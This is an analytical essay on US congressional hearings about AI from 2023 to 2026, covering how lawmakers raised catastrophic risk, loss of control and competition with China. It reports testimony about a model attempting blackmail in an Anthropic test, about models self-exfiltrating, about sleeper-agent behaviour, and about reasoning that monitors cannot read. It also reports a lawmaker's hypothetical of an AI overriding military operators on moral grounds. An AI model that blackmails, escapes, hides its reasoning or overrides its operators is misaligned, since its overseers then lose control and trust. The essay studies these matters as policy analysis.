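Altman's opening statement asked for licences without saying what danger would justify them. Three senators came closer than Blumenthal to identifying that danger, and only one of the three mentioned catastrophe.

Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that they may regulate it anyway and harm it, and that there is probably a "berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" that could use AI to "kill all of us" and make people suffer until they died. He then asked them to name two or three reforms in plain English.

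Montgomery proposed transparency, and Kennedy interrupted her with "Governance by whom?", "Which rules?" and "Such as?" Marcus proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs, an agency able to recall products, and money for safety research. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and safety standards "focused on what you said in your third hypothesis". He gave the example of testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from the company's computers.

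Altman's most specific statement to the senators about loss of control was a reply to something close to a joke. Kennedy had described people who use AI to kill, intentionally or not, which is mostly misuse, but Altman answered with a test for a system that acts by itself. Kennedy asked him to send more information, then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency and whether he made a lot of money. But Kennedy later asked about the tests in a written question, the one Altman answered without giving a list.

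It is hard to say what Kennedy believed. He asked others to assume the hypothesis, which doesn't mean he believed it, even though it included the word "likely." He gave as much weight to the danger of bad regulation as to the danger of being killed, and when Marcus suggested the safety review, Kennedy replied, "I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one."

Senator Mazie Hirono's doubts about licensing led Altman to explain why he wanted it. He had suggested labelling AI-generated images, and she pointed out that "you don't need an entire licensing scheme" for that. He agreed, and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. He had now connected his main proposal to the first step of the risk argument. Hirono agreed that AGI could do major harm and turned to Marcus.

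Ossoff asked Altman to define what a law would regulate. Altman said the easiest option was a threshold of computing power, but he preferred one based on what a model can do. Ossoff asked which abilities should count. Altman wanted to send a considered reply later, but Ossoff told him to "opine" anyway. Altman named two: the ability to change people's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create new biological agents. Because Ossoff pressed him, Altman gave an example of catastrophic misuse on the record that he had left out of his speech.

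Graham's leading questions revealed more about his own views than about Altman's. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence, whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee them, and whether it should be able to put a company out of business. Altman agreed each time. When Montgomery tried to qualify her answer, Graham cut in repeatedly and concluded, "So, IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting."

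Graham's reasons for supporting a licence are less certain, because he compared AI to a ladder as well as to a nuclear plant. A ladder maker must meet certain standards and can be sued if the ladder breaks, but doesn't need permission to start. Regulators license nuclear plants in advance partly because no lawsuit could repair the worst accident. Graham didn't choose between the two comparisons, so his support for a licence is poor evidence that he accepted the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

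### Social media and Section 230

The assumption that senators shared most widely in May was about social media. Nine of the thirteen used the term, and six of those nine presented social media as a mistake or a failure that AI policy should not repeat.

Much of this concerned Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Graham explained that if he slandered you on a billboard, you could sue him, but Congress had decided that you could not sue the company that put it up. He then described a mother who reports three times that an app is being used to bully her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child kills herself. All three witnesses agreed that AI companies should not have this protection. Marcus gave the main legal reason, that a chatbot generates text while a social network reproduces what somebody else wrote. He also warned that it was not yet settled whether the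 law covered AI. By July, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill specifying that it did not.

The senators drew different lessons from the history of social media. Durbin regretted that platforms had been given legal immunity. Senator Chris Coons thought regulation had come too late, and said that the consequences of being late with AI would be greater "by orders of magnitude". Senator Alex Padilla worried that AI companies would neglect languages other than English, as the platforms had. Hawley saw a resemblance in who would own the technology, saying in July that "it's all the same people", meaning Google, Microsoft and Meta.

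The comparison to social media probably helped the witnesses, because it gave senators a reason to act early, as the catastrophic-risk argument also does, without requiring them to believe anything about superhuman machines. It also suggested that they should look for harm in products used by millions of people, since that is how social media did its damage. A law based on that experience would concentrate on users, content and children, and could easily miss a system that causes harm inside a laboratory before anyone has bought it.

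When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about false information on polling places, Altman objected to the comparison with social media. "This is not social media," he told her, explaining that a person uses ChatGPT alone and the text spreads only if that person posts it somewhere. The distinction is fair, though it places some of the responsibility on other companies.

### Elections first, in July

The July hearing began with three opening statements on biological attack, rogue AI and machines taking control. Blumenthal praised the witnesses, compared their warning to a siren, and then asked each of them about immediate threats to the 2024 election.

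He explained his choice by saying there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress." The question is therefore better evidence of what he thought would get his colleagues' attention than of what he feared most. It still shaped the first round. The witnesses discussed watermarks, fake videos and propaganda that Russell said a machine could tailor to "a million people before lunch". Hawley asked who owned the AI companies. Klobuchar asked about election advertising, telephone scams, voice cloning and researchers' access to data, and Blackburn asked about privacy, self-regulation and musicians. Loss of control first came up in the eleventh line of questioning, when Blumenthal began the second round. In May, he had raised the threat to humanity in the second line of questioning.

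In answering the election question, Bengio pointed out that anyone can cheaply retrain a model that a company has released, for example to behave like an internet troll. He suggested that governments stop such releases, which would also limit more dangerous kinds of misuse. Witnesses can answer a question and also use it to advance a different argument, so their answers are worth coding too.

### How Blumenthal restated the timeline

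When Blumenthal turned to superhuman AI, he told the witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," and put it at "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of the three had said this in his opening statement. Amodei had estimated that AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks within two to three years. Bengio had said that human-level intelligence might arrive "within a few years or decades", and Russell had given no date.

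Blumenthal had been more exact in his opening remarks, where he applied the two-year figure to biological dangers. By the second round he had merged this forecast about misuse with the fear of losing control of AI. He applied the figure to superhuman AI and gave the example of a system that could develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water "on its own".

Amodei again partly separated the biological risks from truly autonomous models. He repeated his estimate of two to three years for the biological risks and said that truly autonomous models were further off, though it "might not be a whole lot more than that". Bengio said more plainly that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that "it could also be a couple of decades". Russell discussed research funding and product recalls but didn't address the date, which should not count as agreement.

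In the same answer, Bengio said that by his calculations, the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". This figure deserves more suspicion than it got, and nobody asked how he had calculated it. He also did not give the starting probability, so the reduction could be from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

A restatement like Blumenthal's shows what a lawmaker took away from the testimony, but it should never be quoted in place of the testimony. Someone who quotes "all of you agree" as the view of three experts in 2023 attributes to Bengio a claim that he corrected within minutes.

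### Other reasons for asking a question

Members often say why they are asking. Klobuchar told the May hearing that she chaired the Rules Committee, which handles election law, and that dealing with election misinformation was part of her job there. Coons announced that the subcommittee he chaired would hold hearings on patents and copyright. The subcommittee that held both 2023 hearings covers privacy, technology and the law, so the seven lines of questioning on privacy, children, liability and Section 230 in May are roughly what one would expect whatever its members believed.

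Other questions reflect the concerns of a lawmaker's constituents. In May, Blackburn, of Tennessee, asked about songs in the style of Garth Brooks. In July she reported that the singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify country playlist 13 times before it suggested a woman. These are real complaints from an industry centred on Nashville, but they are almost no evidence of Blackburn's view on whether AI could cause extinction.

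A lawmaker may ask a question to support a pending bill rather than out of curiosity. Klobuchar asked about payment for local news, and when Marcus predicted that unreliable websites would make things worse, she thanked him for making the argument "why we have to mark up this bill again in June". Staff influence is harder to see in a transcript. Klobuchar and Hirono both described chatbot experiments their offices had run, and Hawley based a question about elections on a recent research paper that an aide may well have found.

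Some members ask questions simply to learn. Hawley introduced his May questions as an attempt "to get my head around" what language models can do. Representative Josh Brecheen, a subcommittee chair, called a House hearing on cybersecurity and emerging technology an "exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts", according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. A vague or odd question from such a member may reflect unfamiliarity rather than a settled view.

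Some members use hearings to send the public a political message rather than to gather information, which political scientists call grandstanding. Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, measured it in nearly 13,000 House committee hearings held between 1997 and 2016. People judged a sample of members' statements, and a statistical model trained on those judgements scored the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had less power over legislation. Minority-party members did so more when the other party controlled both Congress and the White House, and on powerful committees ordinary members did so more than chairs.

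Hearings also supply information, but committees choose who provides it. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2023) collected records of about 74,000 congressional hearings and 755,000 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which ones they called. A lawmaker who questions a friendly witness may therefore already know the answer and want it on the record.

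Neither result shows whether a given member is sincere. A senator can perform for the cameras and still believe what they say. Park's scores also come from the House, whose members and rules differ from the Senate's.

A member is more likely to have held an assumption before a hearing if they expressed it before the witnesses spoke, repeated it on a different committee, or kept it after a witness disagreed. Hawley's concern about corporate power fits these criteria well. In his July 2023 opening he called control of AI by a few corporations and governments "the true nightmare". None of the witnesses then spoke about ownership, but his first questions were about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10 per cent, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which he put near 49 per cent. Later he asked about Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual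 text for OpenAI for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

Hawley's belief in lawsuits also held up over time. In May 2023 he said that the industries agencies regulate usually capture them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" When Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more, Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought it would be slower than Congress. More than three years later, Hawley was still arguing for liability, this time on a committee with a different subject.

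Blackburn's interest in musicians is not good evidence of her other views, because Tennessee's music industry explains it equally well. The interest may still be sincere.

The absence of a question is even weaker evidence of a lawmaker's assumptions. Blumenthal noted in May that the hearing had not dealt with national security, although classified briefings on the subject "have abounded" in the Armed Services Committee, where he also sat. The print of the July hearing lists Ossoff as present but contains no question from him.

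### The House roundtable of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The Office of Rep. Min republished a news article about it, which readers can use to compare what eight members took for granted. The reporter chose which remarks to include, so the article is not a basis for counting topics.

Several lawmakers raised familiar subjects. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons about pornographic fakes, and Yassamin Ansari about energy consumption and the use of AI in the war with Iran. Eric Burlison compared an automated factory to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

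Eli Crane asked the question that gave the article its headline. He said that AI was "not going anywhere", then asked whether anyone on the panel believed, in any way, that the race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Unlike Blumenthal in 2023, he named the danger and did not suggest a milder interpretation. But he had already ruled out stopping AI, so a witness who answered yes would have had to explain what else to do.

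Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank where Omaar worked, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He also urged the government to fund safety research seriously, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns.

John McGuire's concern is harder to classify. He feared that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had concluded that the action was immoral. His concern was about military use, but he assumed that a system could have values of its own and act on them against its operators. That is close to what researchers mean by loss of control, although they mostly worry about systems whose aims are wrong or can't be corrected, rather than systems that are too scrupulous.

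The article's quotations don't fully support its description of the whole conversation as turning existential. Dave Min feared "a revolution on our hands" as people in members' districts began to feel the effects of AI. Maxwell Frost imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire" because Congress had failed to act. Either man could have had unemployment in mind. Only Crane clearly referred to human destruction, and he did so in a question.

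### September 2026

By the hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, senators no longer needed to ask whether an AI system might act against its makers' wishes, because the Hugging Face breach had happened in July. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) had reported before the hearing that senators of both parties were separately demanding information. A question about loss of control in September may therefore show only that the senator had followed the news.

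Hawley stated his view of extinction directly, which is better evidence than coded questions. LaCasse reported that he said he was unsure AI would go that far but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. This view fits the remedy he proposed. According to Roll Call, he told the hearing that AI agents are "a product" and that people who make one recklessly should be responsible for the damage. If he had thought extinction likely, he would have needed a remedy that works before the damage is done.

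Hawley asked about liability to gather support for a position he already held. The day before, he had announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Ohm, the witness, wanted to go further and recommended strict liability for the most serious harms.

Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, said that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and needed to ensure that they were not "empty declarations". He was responding to safety commitments that AI executives had signed at the White House the day before, which President Trump called "morally binding". Ashley Moody, a Republican, asked about fraud and harm to children, much as senators had in 2023, but also about incident reporting and information sharing. Several others asked about China.

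In the most technical question in the press accounts, Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," according to Liu. Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before. A senator then asked how anyone could monitor such systems. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable solution yet, and that training other models to translate would be "very brittle".

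In this exchange, unlike Blumenthal's in May 2023, the second question depended on the first answer and exposed a specific weakness in the methods of control. It does not necessarily reflect a belief Gallego held before the hearing. He may have been responding to Kokotajlo's opening statement, which said that researchers' ability to read models' written reasoning was "coming to an end". If so, the exchange is evidence that a witness influenced a senator, which a researcher may find more interesting. Checking Gallego's earlier speeches for the same concern would help to distinguish the two explanations.

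Blumenthal also attended and urged support for a bill he and Hawley had written to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. The bill covers "adverse AI incidents", which could include loss of control, foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, and a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets".

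## Judging what questions about China do to a safety argument

Senators seldom asked about China in 2023. By 2025, committees were naming the rivalry in hearing titles, and a witness who warned of catastrophe could expect someone to bring up China.

A China question is one that treats AI policy as part of competition with China. It usually concerns step 5 of the catastrophic-risk argument, the claim that competition stops developers from holding back, and raises the objection that an American law may give China the lead. But lawmakers also bring up China for other purposes, sometimes in ways that help the witness who gave the warning.

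### Four uses and a test for each

- Veto: the lawmaker argues that safety rules would mean losing to China. To test for this, imagine a much lighter rule, such as a duty to report incidents. If the objection would apply just as strongly, the lawmaker is rejecting rules in general.
- Redirection: the lawmaker moves from how AI systems behave to who makes the chips and where the factories are. Replace "AI" with "oil". If the exchange still makes sense, it is no longer about the safety of AI.
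- Support: the lawmaker treats the danger of AI as a reason for export controls or better security. Suppose AI were easy to control and hard to misuse. If the lawmaker's reasons would be just as good, the danger isn't supporting the policy.
- Opening: the lawmaker treats China as a possible party to an agreement. Look for something that both countries would have to do, and for a way that each could check on the other.

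Lawmakers can switch from one purpose for raising China to another within a single turn, so each line of questioning needs its own code, recorded with the words the code is based on.

### Graham, Hawley and Blumenthal in 2023

In May 2023, Graham said that no scheme for regulating AI would work without China. At the same hearing he supported a licence and an agency that could revoke it, so he was probably stating a condition for success. That is closer to an opening than a veto, although a senator could use the claim on its own against any American rule. The opening is vague unless he also specified what China should agree to.

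In July, Amodei gave senators an early example of using rivalry to argue for safety rules, although he spoke of "adversaries" and did not name China. He first recommended securing the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on company servers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, he said this would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He was arguing that the country should use the time a lead provides to make AI safer, so someone who wants to keep the lead without doing this accepts only half of his argument.

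Hawley asked about the supply chain but not the standards. He noted that the supply chain was the first recommendation in Amodei's written testimony and asked where most of the chips were made. Amodei named TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Hawley then asked about restricting or banning components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and suggested thinking "in the other direction", about American technology that ends up in the wrong place, such as a model stolen by a hostile state or a criminal group. That would have brought the discussion back to dangerous models, but Hawley instead asked the witnesses to imagine a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan and its effect on AI production.

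Russell answered that an invasion the next day would leave the country in "a huge amount of trouble". He understood that there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories if one happened. Hawley concluded that "strategic decoupling" from China was vital at every possible point in the supply chain.

Nearly all of this would make sense with oil in place of AI, so it counts as redirection. It was a mild case, since Amodei had raised the subject himself and Hawley later asked all three witnesses an open question about what Congress should do. Amodei also went along with it, saying that moving chip production home might take five to seven years, while some "very scary applications" were two to three years away, so the move had to go faster. On those figures, the new factories would open two to five years after those applications arrived, and although they might protect the chip supply, they would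 not make any model safer.

Blumenthal instead asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI, and whether there were rogue nations "whom we need to bring into some international body of cooperation". He had already said in his opening remarks that China apparently agreed that AI should not govern the use of nuclear weapons, so he assumed that the two governments could share at least one limit on AI.

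Russell thought the closest competitor in basic research was probably the United Kingdom. He had visited Chinese institutions a month earlier and told senators that "we've slightly overstated the level of threat that they currently present". He said Chinese developers were mostly building copies that performed worse than the American originals. He had sat on a panel that gave awards to the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups, and he estimated that about 40 of them had state security as their main customer. But he added that China's intent to lead was "definitely there", and that it was probably investing more public money than the United States.

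Russell's estimate weakens a veto, because a country with a comfortable lead can delay somewhat without losing it. But he was describing Chinese laboratories in mid-2023, and he limited the estimate with the word "currently". Anyone who uses it in a later debate needs newer evidence about the gap.

Bengio went beyond Blumenthal's question. "We need to agree with China on these safety measures," he said, and he called China "the first interlocutor". He said every country should follow basic safety rules, perhaps through the United Nations, because somebody could build a dangerous system wherever the rules did not apply. But he said the United States should develop defences against rogue AI with its allies, and keep some of that research secret. His proposal for shared rules meets the first half of the test for an opening, since both countries would have to follow them. Bengio didn't explain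 how either country could check on the other, and Blumenthal moved on to Anthropic's safety tests without asking.

### The Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz presided over a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. The witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four worked for companies that sell AI or the equipment to run it.

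The blogger thezvi condensed the session into a satirical script in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Only the words inside quotation marks are the speakers' own. He wants stricter rules and disliked most of what he heard, and he gets Senator Tim Sheehy's title wrong and misspells his name. His script is useful for finding passages in the video, but a poor source for anything outside the quotation marks. He says the hearing contained "almost zero mentions of any catastrophic risks" and no mentions of existential risks.

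Cruz offered a choice between America's history of "entrepreneurial freedom" and "the command and control policies of Europe". Because he described only two options, even a light rule would count as European. In a hearing about beating China, the European option was the losing one, so his framing amounted to a veto on any regulation. In thezvi's paraphrase, Senator Brian Shatz objected that nobody was proposing European laws and asked whether having no rules would suit the witnesses. Altman, who by then opposed the kind of government approval he had requested in 2023, replied that "some policy is good" but could easily go too far.

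Sheehy came closest to mentioning loss of control. He joked about "Terminator and Skynet coming after us", said he slept better knowing who was behind the wheel, and asked each witness for five words on what government should do to make sure "we win this AI race". Smith wanted more electricians and broader AI education. Intrator wanted to make it easier to build large things, Su wanted policies "to help us run faster", and Altman asked for policy that took account of supply chains. None of the witnesses returned to Skynet, and Sheehy's question about the race didn't require them to.

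Senator Andy Kim asked what the race was, again in the blogger's paraphrase. Smith talked about export rules for chips, and Altman about getting other countries to use American chips and ChatGPT together. If the race is for customers, the country that sells the most wins, and whether anyone can control the product hardly comes up. A researcher needs to know what a speaker means by "winning" before deciding whether a safety rule would get in the way.

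### Beall's two races and Clark's testimony

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told the House Select Committee hearing of 25 June 2025 that the United States was in two AI races. The first was a familiar contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation. He said that if any country developed superintelligence under present conditions, the result could be an existential crisis.

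He made different proposals for the two races. For the first, he wanted the United States to stop China's military from buying, stealing or downloading American technology, and to speed up its own industry through deregulation. He said the second, the superintelligence race, "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested narrow talks with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, provided each side could verify it.

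This distinction directly answers the veto, since a limit on superintelligence need not slow the sale of ordinary AI products. But the same companies, chips and researchers serve both races. Beall also blurred the distinction at the end, when he spoke of "the ASI [artificial superintelligence] race with China". A member who wanted only deregulation and export controls could quote him accurately and leave out the treaty.

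Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, used the rivalry with China to argue for safety work. He told the committee that winning was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" and that "we have to get safety right". He warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek also posed this risk. He asked the government to tighten export controls and get better at testing models. Thomas Mahnken, the third witness, focused on keeping a technical lead.

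*Congress Asks Better Questions*, another post, by thezvi, goes through the hearing member by member. He worked from the video without a transcript, so the wording needs checking, but he gives timestamps for Seth Moulton's question about an agreement (56:50) and Jill Tokuda's statement on superintelligence (1:30:20). Five members raised loss of control or limits on the most dangerous systems.

| Member | What the member raised | What a witness replied |
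|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | A "rogue AI army" in a film clip; no release of AGI, American or Chinese, until it is safe | Nothing on control; Clark later agreed that DeepSeek lacked proper safeguards |
| Neal Dunn | An Anthropic test in which its model Claude attempted blackmail; hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour | Clark: no need to worry, because Anthropic publishes such findings; testing for sleeper agents would probably take a month |
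| Seth Moulton | What an agreement like the Geneva Conventions should cover | Beall: missile systems and autonomous weapons; time ran out as he reached superintelligence |
| Jill Tokuda | Superintelligence | Nothing, because she had used up her time |
| Nathaniel Moran | AI that does its own research; a red line for China | Clark: more research, and no blackmailing system should design its successor; Beall: automated research is the red line |

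Dunn told Clark, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better", which seems fair. Publishing a bad result tells people that a problem exists but doesn't fix it. Clark's better point was that somebody should study Chinese models as closely, since their makers might not publish what they find.

Moran's questions show how quickly one member can change what a question about China does to a safety argument. He first asked Clark what mattered most for winning the race. Clark listed electricity, computing power and government infrastructure, so the question redirected the discussion away from safety. Moran then noted that AI systems increasingly write their own rules and would soon do their own research. When he asked what China must not be allowed to do, Beall said automating AI research. The danger Moran had raised became a reason to limit automated AI research, but only in China.

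That limit would also have affected American companies. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told senators that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. If it would be intolerable for China to do this because people might lose control of the results, the same reasoning applies to a laboratory in San Francisco. An objection that China would win is about who gets there first and has little to do with safety.

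Another member asked Clark whether the law should require outside checks on models. Clark said it was too early because the country first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He also described the difficulty of "weighing safety" against moving as quickly as possible. Earlier in the hearing, he had told a member named Johnson that he did not yet see a trade-off, because people buy cars with airbags and seat belts and would buy safe AI for similar reasons. Both answers can be true, since customers may pay for reliability while a compulsory test still delays a release. But quoting only the earlier one makes Anthropic's position sound simpler than it was. Mahnken, asked the same question, said that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, and that no similar discussion was going on in China.

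According to thezvi, Clark "constantly pulled back from the brink" and left out how worried Anthropic was. That criticism is plausible for his answer to Dunn but less convincing for his testimony as a whole, because he raised safety at the start of his speech and told members that powerful AI might arrive within two years.

### Chips at the Senate Banking Committee, June 2026

A year later the Senate Banking Committee discussed China mainly as a buyer of chips. At the hearing on 11 June 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, said the United States "cannot afford to let China or any other adversary gain a ...", according to *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (IANS, 2026). *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that members of both parties wanted to keep the American lead.

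Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a hearing on AI, but he refused to come. At the hearing, she asked David Feith, who had served on President Trump's National Security Council, how worried people should be about advanced chips reaching China. Feith said he was "very worried", citing China's military, domestic repression and commercial ambitions. He added that chip sales would help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones in other countries. *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), a release from the committee's Democrats, includes his answer along with Warren's opening statement and questions.

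Warren then asked whether Congress should pass three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China, the MATCH Act would keep China from getting the equipment to make its own, and the Chip Security Act would help the government track smuggled chips. Feith said yes to all three. Warren spent the rest of her turn on the financial risks of the AI boom, including a question to Sarah Myers West.

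Feith's reasons would be just as good if AI were perfectly controllable, so this isn't support in the sense of the third test. It isn't really redirection either, because Warren had not been discussing model safety. The bills could still help someone worried about loss of control. An export ban might preserve the breathing room that Amodei wanted in 2023, and a chip-tracking system could help two governments verify an agreement. But Warren and Feith didn't offer these possible effects as reasons for the bills.

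### Pauses and treaties in autumn 2026

The disagreement became explicit at the 30 September 2026 hearing on rogue AI agents. After the witnesses had discussed AI that improves its own successors, Joni Ernst, a Republican, told them, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Liu reports that she also wanted stronger safeguards. Her objection was therefore to a pause, and a witness who asked for incident reports or outside tests could have accepted it. Gary Peters, a Democrat, did not use competition with China to reject any rule. He said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits.

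Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, disputed the premise, which he called "this whole China hypothesis". He asked whether a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would really let "AI rogue agents" run loose in its tightly controlled economy and society. It is a good question, because a government that censors chatbots has its own reasons to fear a system it cannot control. But censorship restricts what the public sees, and the same government could ban products it cannot control while pressing its laboratories to build more capable systems in secret. Gallego's question therefore casts more doubt on the idea that China would deploy AI carelessly than on the idea that it would race in secret.

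Democrats were also proposing agreements with Beijing. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek an agreement with common testing rules when he met President Xi Jinping, and asked him to consider a mutual pause. In the House, Ro Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the Select Committee that heard Beall and Clark, asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American laboratories in slowing development until safeguards caught up. None replied by his deadline of 22 September.

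Khanna wrote to them again. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) quotes his letter to their executives: "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology." He asked whether they were working on systems that improve themselves, how they would shut one down, and whether they would allow independent inspections. He also asked the US intelligence agencies to assess how well Xi and the Communist Party understood catastrophic AI risks. That assessment would be more useful than another exchange of opinions between senators, because so many arguments on both sides depend on guesses about Beijing.

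In *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, Khanna (2026) made the case to Fox News readers for a treaty with five parts: a pause on superintelligence, a pause on self-improving AI, compulsory kill switches, compulsory audits, and verification. The summary of his article refers to "superintelligence", while in December he spoke of a pause on AGI, which he defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities. He very likely meant the same thing, but a keyword search for either term would miss one version. The proposal meets both halves of the test for an opening.

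Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*, described a House hearing that Khanna led on 23 September, with Miriam Vogel of EqualAI as a witness. It was probably a "shadow hearing", which minority members hold without the committee's authority, because Khanna belonged to the minority and a later report mentions a previous shadow hearing. If so, it is evidence of what Khanna and his colleagues wanted to discuss, but not evidence that the Republican majority wanted to examine a treaty.

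Committee Democrats held another shadow hearing in early December. The witnesses were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ben Angel Chang of the Center for American Continuity and Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress. Khanna told them that "whether we win or we lose, those risks could not be greater", according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). In the same speech, he treated China both as a reason to keep the lead and as a partner in giving up part of the race. He said attackers were already using China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, to launch automated attacks, and called this "a strong case for making sure we stay ahead". He also conceded that a full treaty would not come soon under Trump, and proposed quicker steps, starting with protecting the internet.

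### The case for racing and the case against

Those who fear falling behind can argue that if a Chinese laboratory could create the same danger, American restraint only changes who creates it, and makes things worse if Chinese developers take fewer precautions. They can also argue that the United States would lose influence, since a country that has fallen behind has less to offer in a negotiation and can't set standards for systems that other countries build. Khanna accepted part of this argument when he said that Congress could not regulate and tax AI if Chinese models became the default.

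On the other side, if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the first country to build it loses too, and hurrying leaves less time to learn how. Much of the race is also between American companies. Kokotajlo told senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing each other", and a US law could slow that race whatever China did. Mahnken described China as a fast follower, but thezvi pointed out that if China mainly copies American advances, a faster leader gives it more to copy, so speeding up after each copy would never end the race.

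A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the United States will build superintelligence first if it hurries, but with a 20 per cent chance of losing control of it. A careful builder would have a 5 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States slowed down alone, China would have a 50 per cent chance of building it first.

If China were as careless as a hurried United States, slowing down would reduce the overall risk of losing control from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent (half of 5 plus half of 20). If China's chance of losing control were 40 per cent, slowing down would raise the overall risk to 22.5 per cent. The two policies would be equally risky if China's chance were 35 per cent.

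An American pause would not necessarily increase the risk of losing control just because China would not pause. China would also have to be considerably more careless than the United States, or very likely to overtake it. Clark's testimony about DeepSeek is some evidence of carelessness, but weak safeguards against misuse don't show how a laboratory would handle a system that resisted control. Russell's 2023 estimate and the fast-follower argument suggest a lower chance that China would overtake the United States.

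The calculation leaves out what China's government might do with a superintelligence it controlled perfectly. Someone who fears that outcome nearly as much as extinction could reasonably want to hurry even at 12.5 per cent. That choice depends on values as well as probabilities, and lawmakers who say the country must win seldom explain which they are relying on.

### Counting mentions

Word counts give a quick comparison of how much attention speakers gave to China and to catastrophe. The table covers the senators' opening remarks from May 2023, everything spoken at the July 2023 hearing, and Warren's published opening statement and exchanges from June 2026. The second column counts "superhuman", "rogue AI", "extinction" and "existential".

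| Text | "China" or "Chinese" | Catastrophic-risk terms |
|---|---|---|
| Senators' openings, May 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole hearing, July 2023 | 9 | 13 |
| Warren's opening and exchanges with witnesses, June 2026 | 18 | 0 |

The counts suggest a large shift towards China, but the texts are too different to compare directly. The July hearing had three witnesses chosen to discuss the dangers of AI, while the 2026 text covers one senator who wanted to stop chip exports. Her questions can't represent the Banking Committee, let alone Congress. A fair comparison would need full transcripts from the same committee on similar subjects, with the counts divided by the number of words spoken.

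The choice of which words to count can also reverse a result. In July 2023 speakers said "Taiwan" seven times and "Beijing" once, nearly always in Hawley's discussion of an invasion. Adding these brings the China total to 17 and puts it ahead of catastrophic risk. But the catastrophic risk total is also too low, because it misses Amodei's phrase about models that "might threaten humanity" and Russell's warning that machines would take control.

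Some matches have little to do with their category. One of the nine July mentions describes Russell's colleague Orville Schell as "a China expert". One of the six uses of "superhuman" is Blumenthal's joke about China, that a country will struggle to build a superhuman thinking machine if it doesn't allow humans to think. In June 2025, Beall first used "existential" to describe the challenge behind headlines on the race with China, and only later applied it to superintelligence.

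A count also records Bengio's call to agree on safety rules with China and Hawley's call to decouple from it as one mention each, while the four tests distinguish them. It also helps to record whether anyone asked about the behaviour of AI systems after China came up. Blumenthal did in July 2023, asking straight after Bengio's answer whether the law should require a way to shut a system down.

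## Tracing how witnesses and lawmakers changed position

In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous". Senators had asked him different questions, at hearings on different subjects and under different presidents, so the change may not be a plain reversal.

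Two statements are worth comparing when they answer the same question in the same kind of setting, such as two prepared speeches, two replies to leading questions, or two company posts. Each quotation needs the question that prompted it, because "disastrous" means little unless the reader knows what the speaker was describing. Proposals are easier to compare when reduced to what each would restrict, above which threshold, and who would enforce it.

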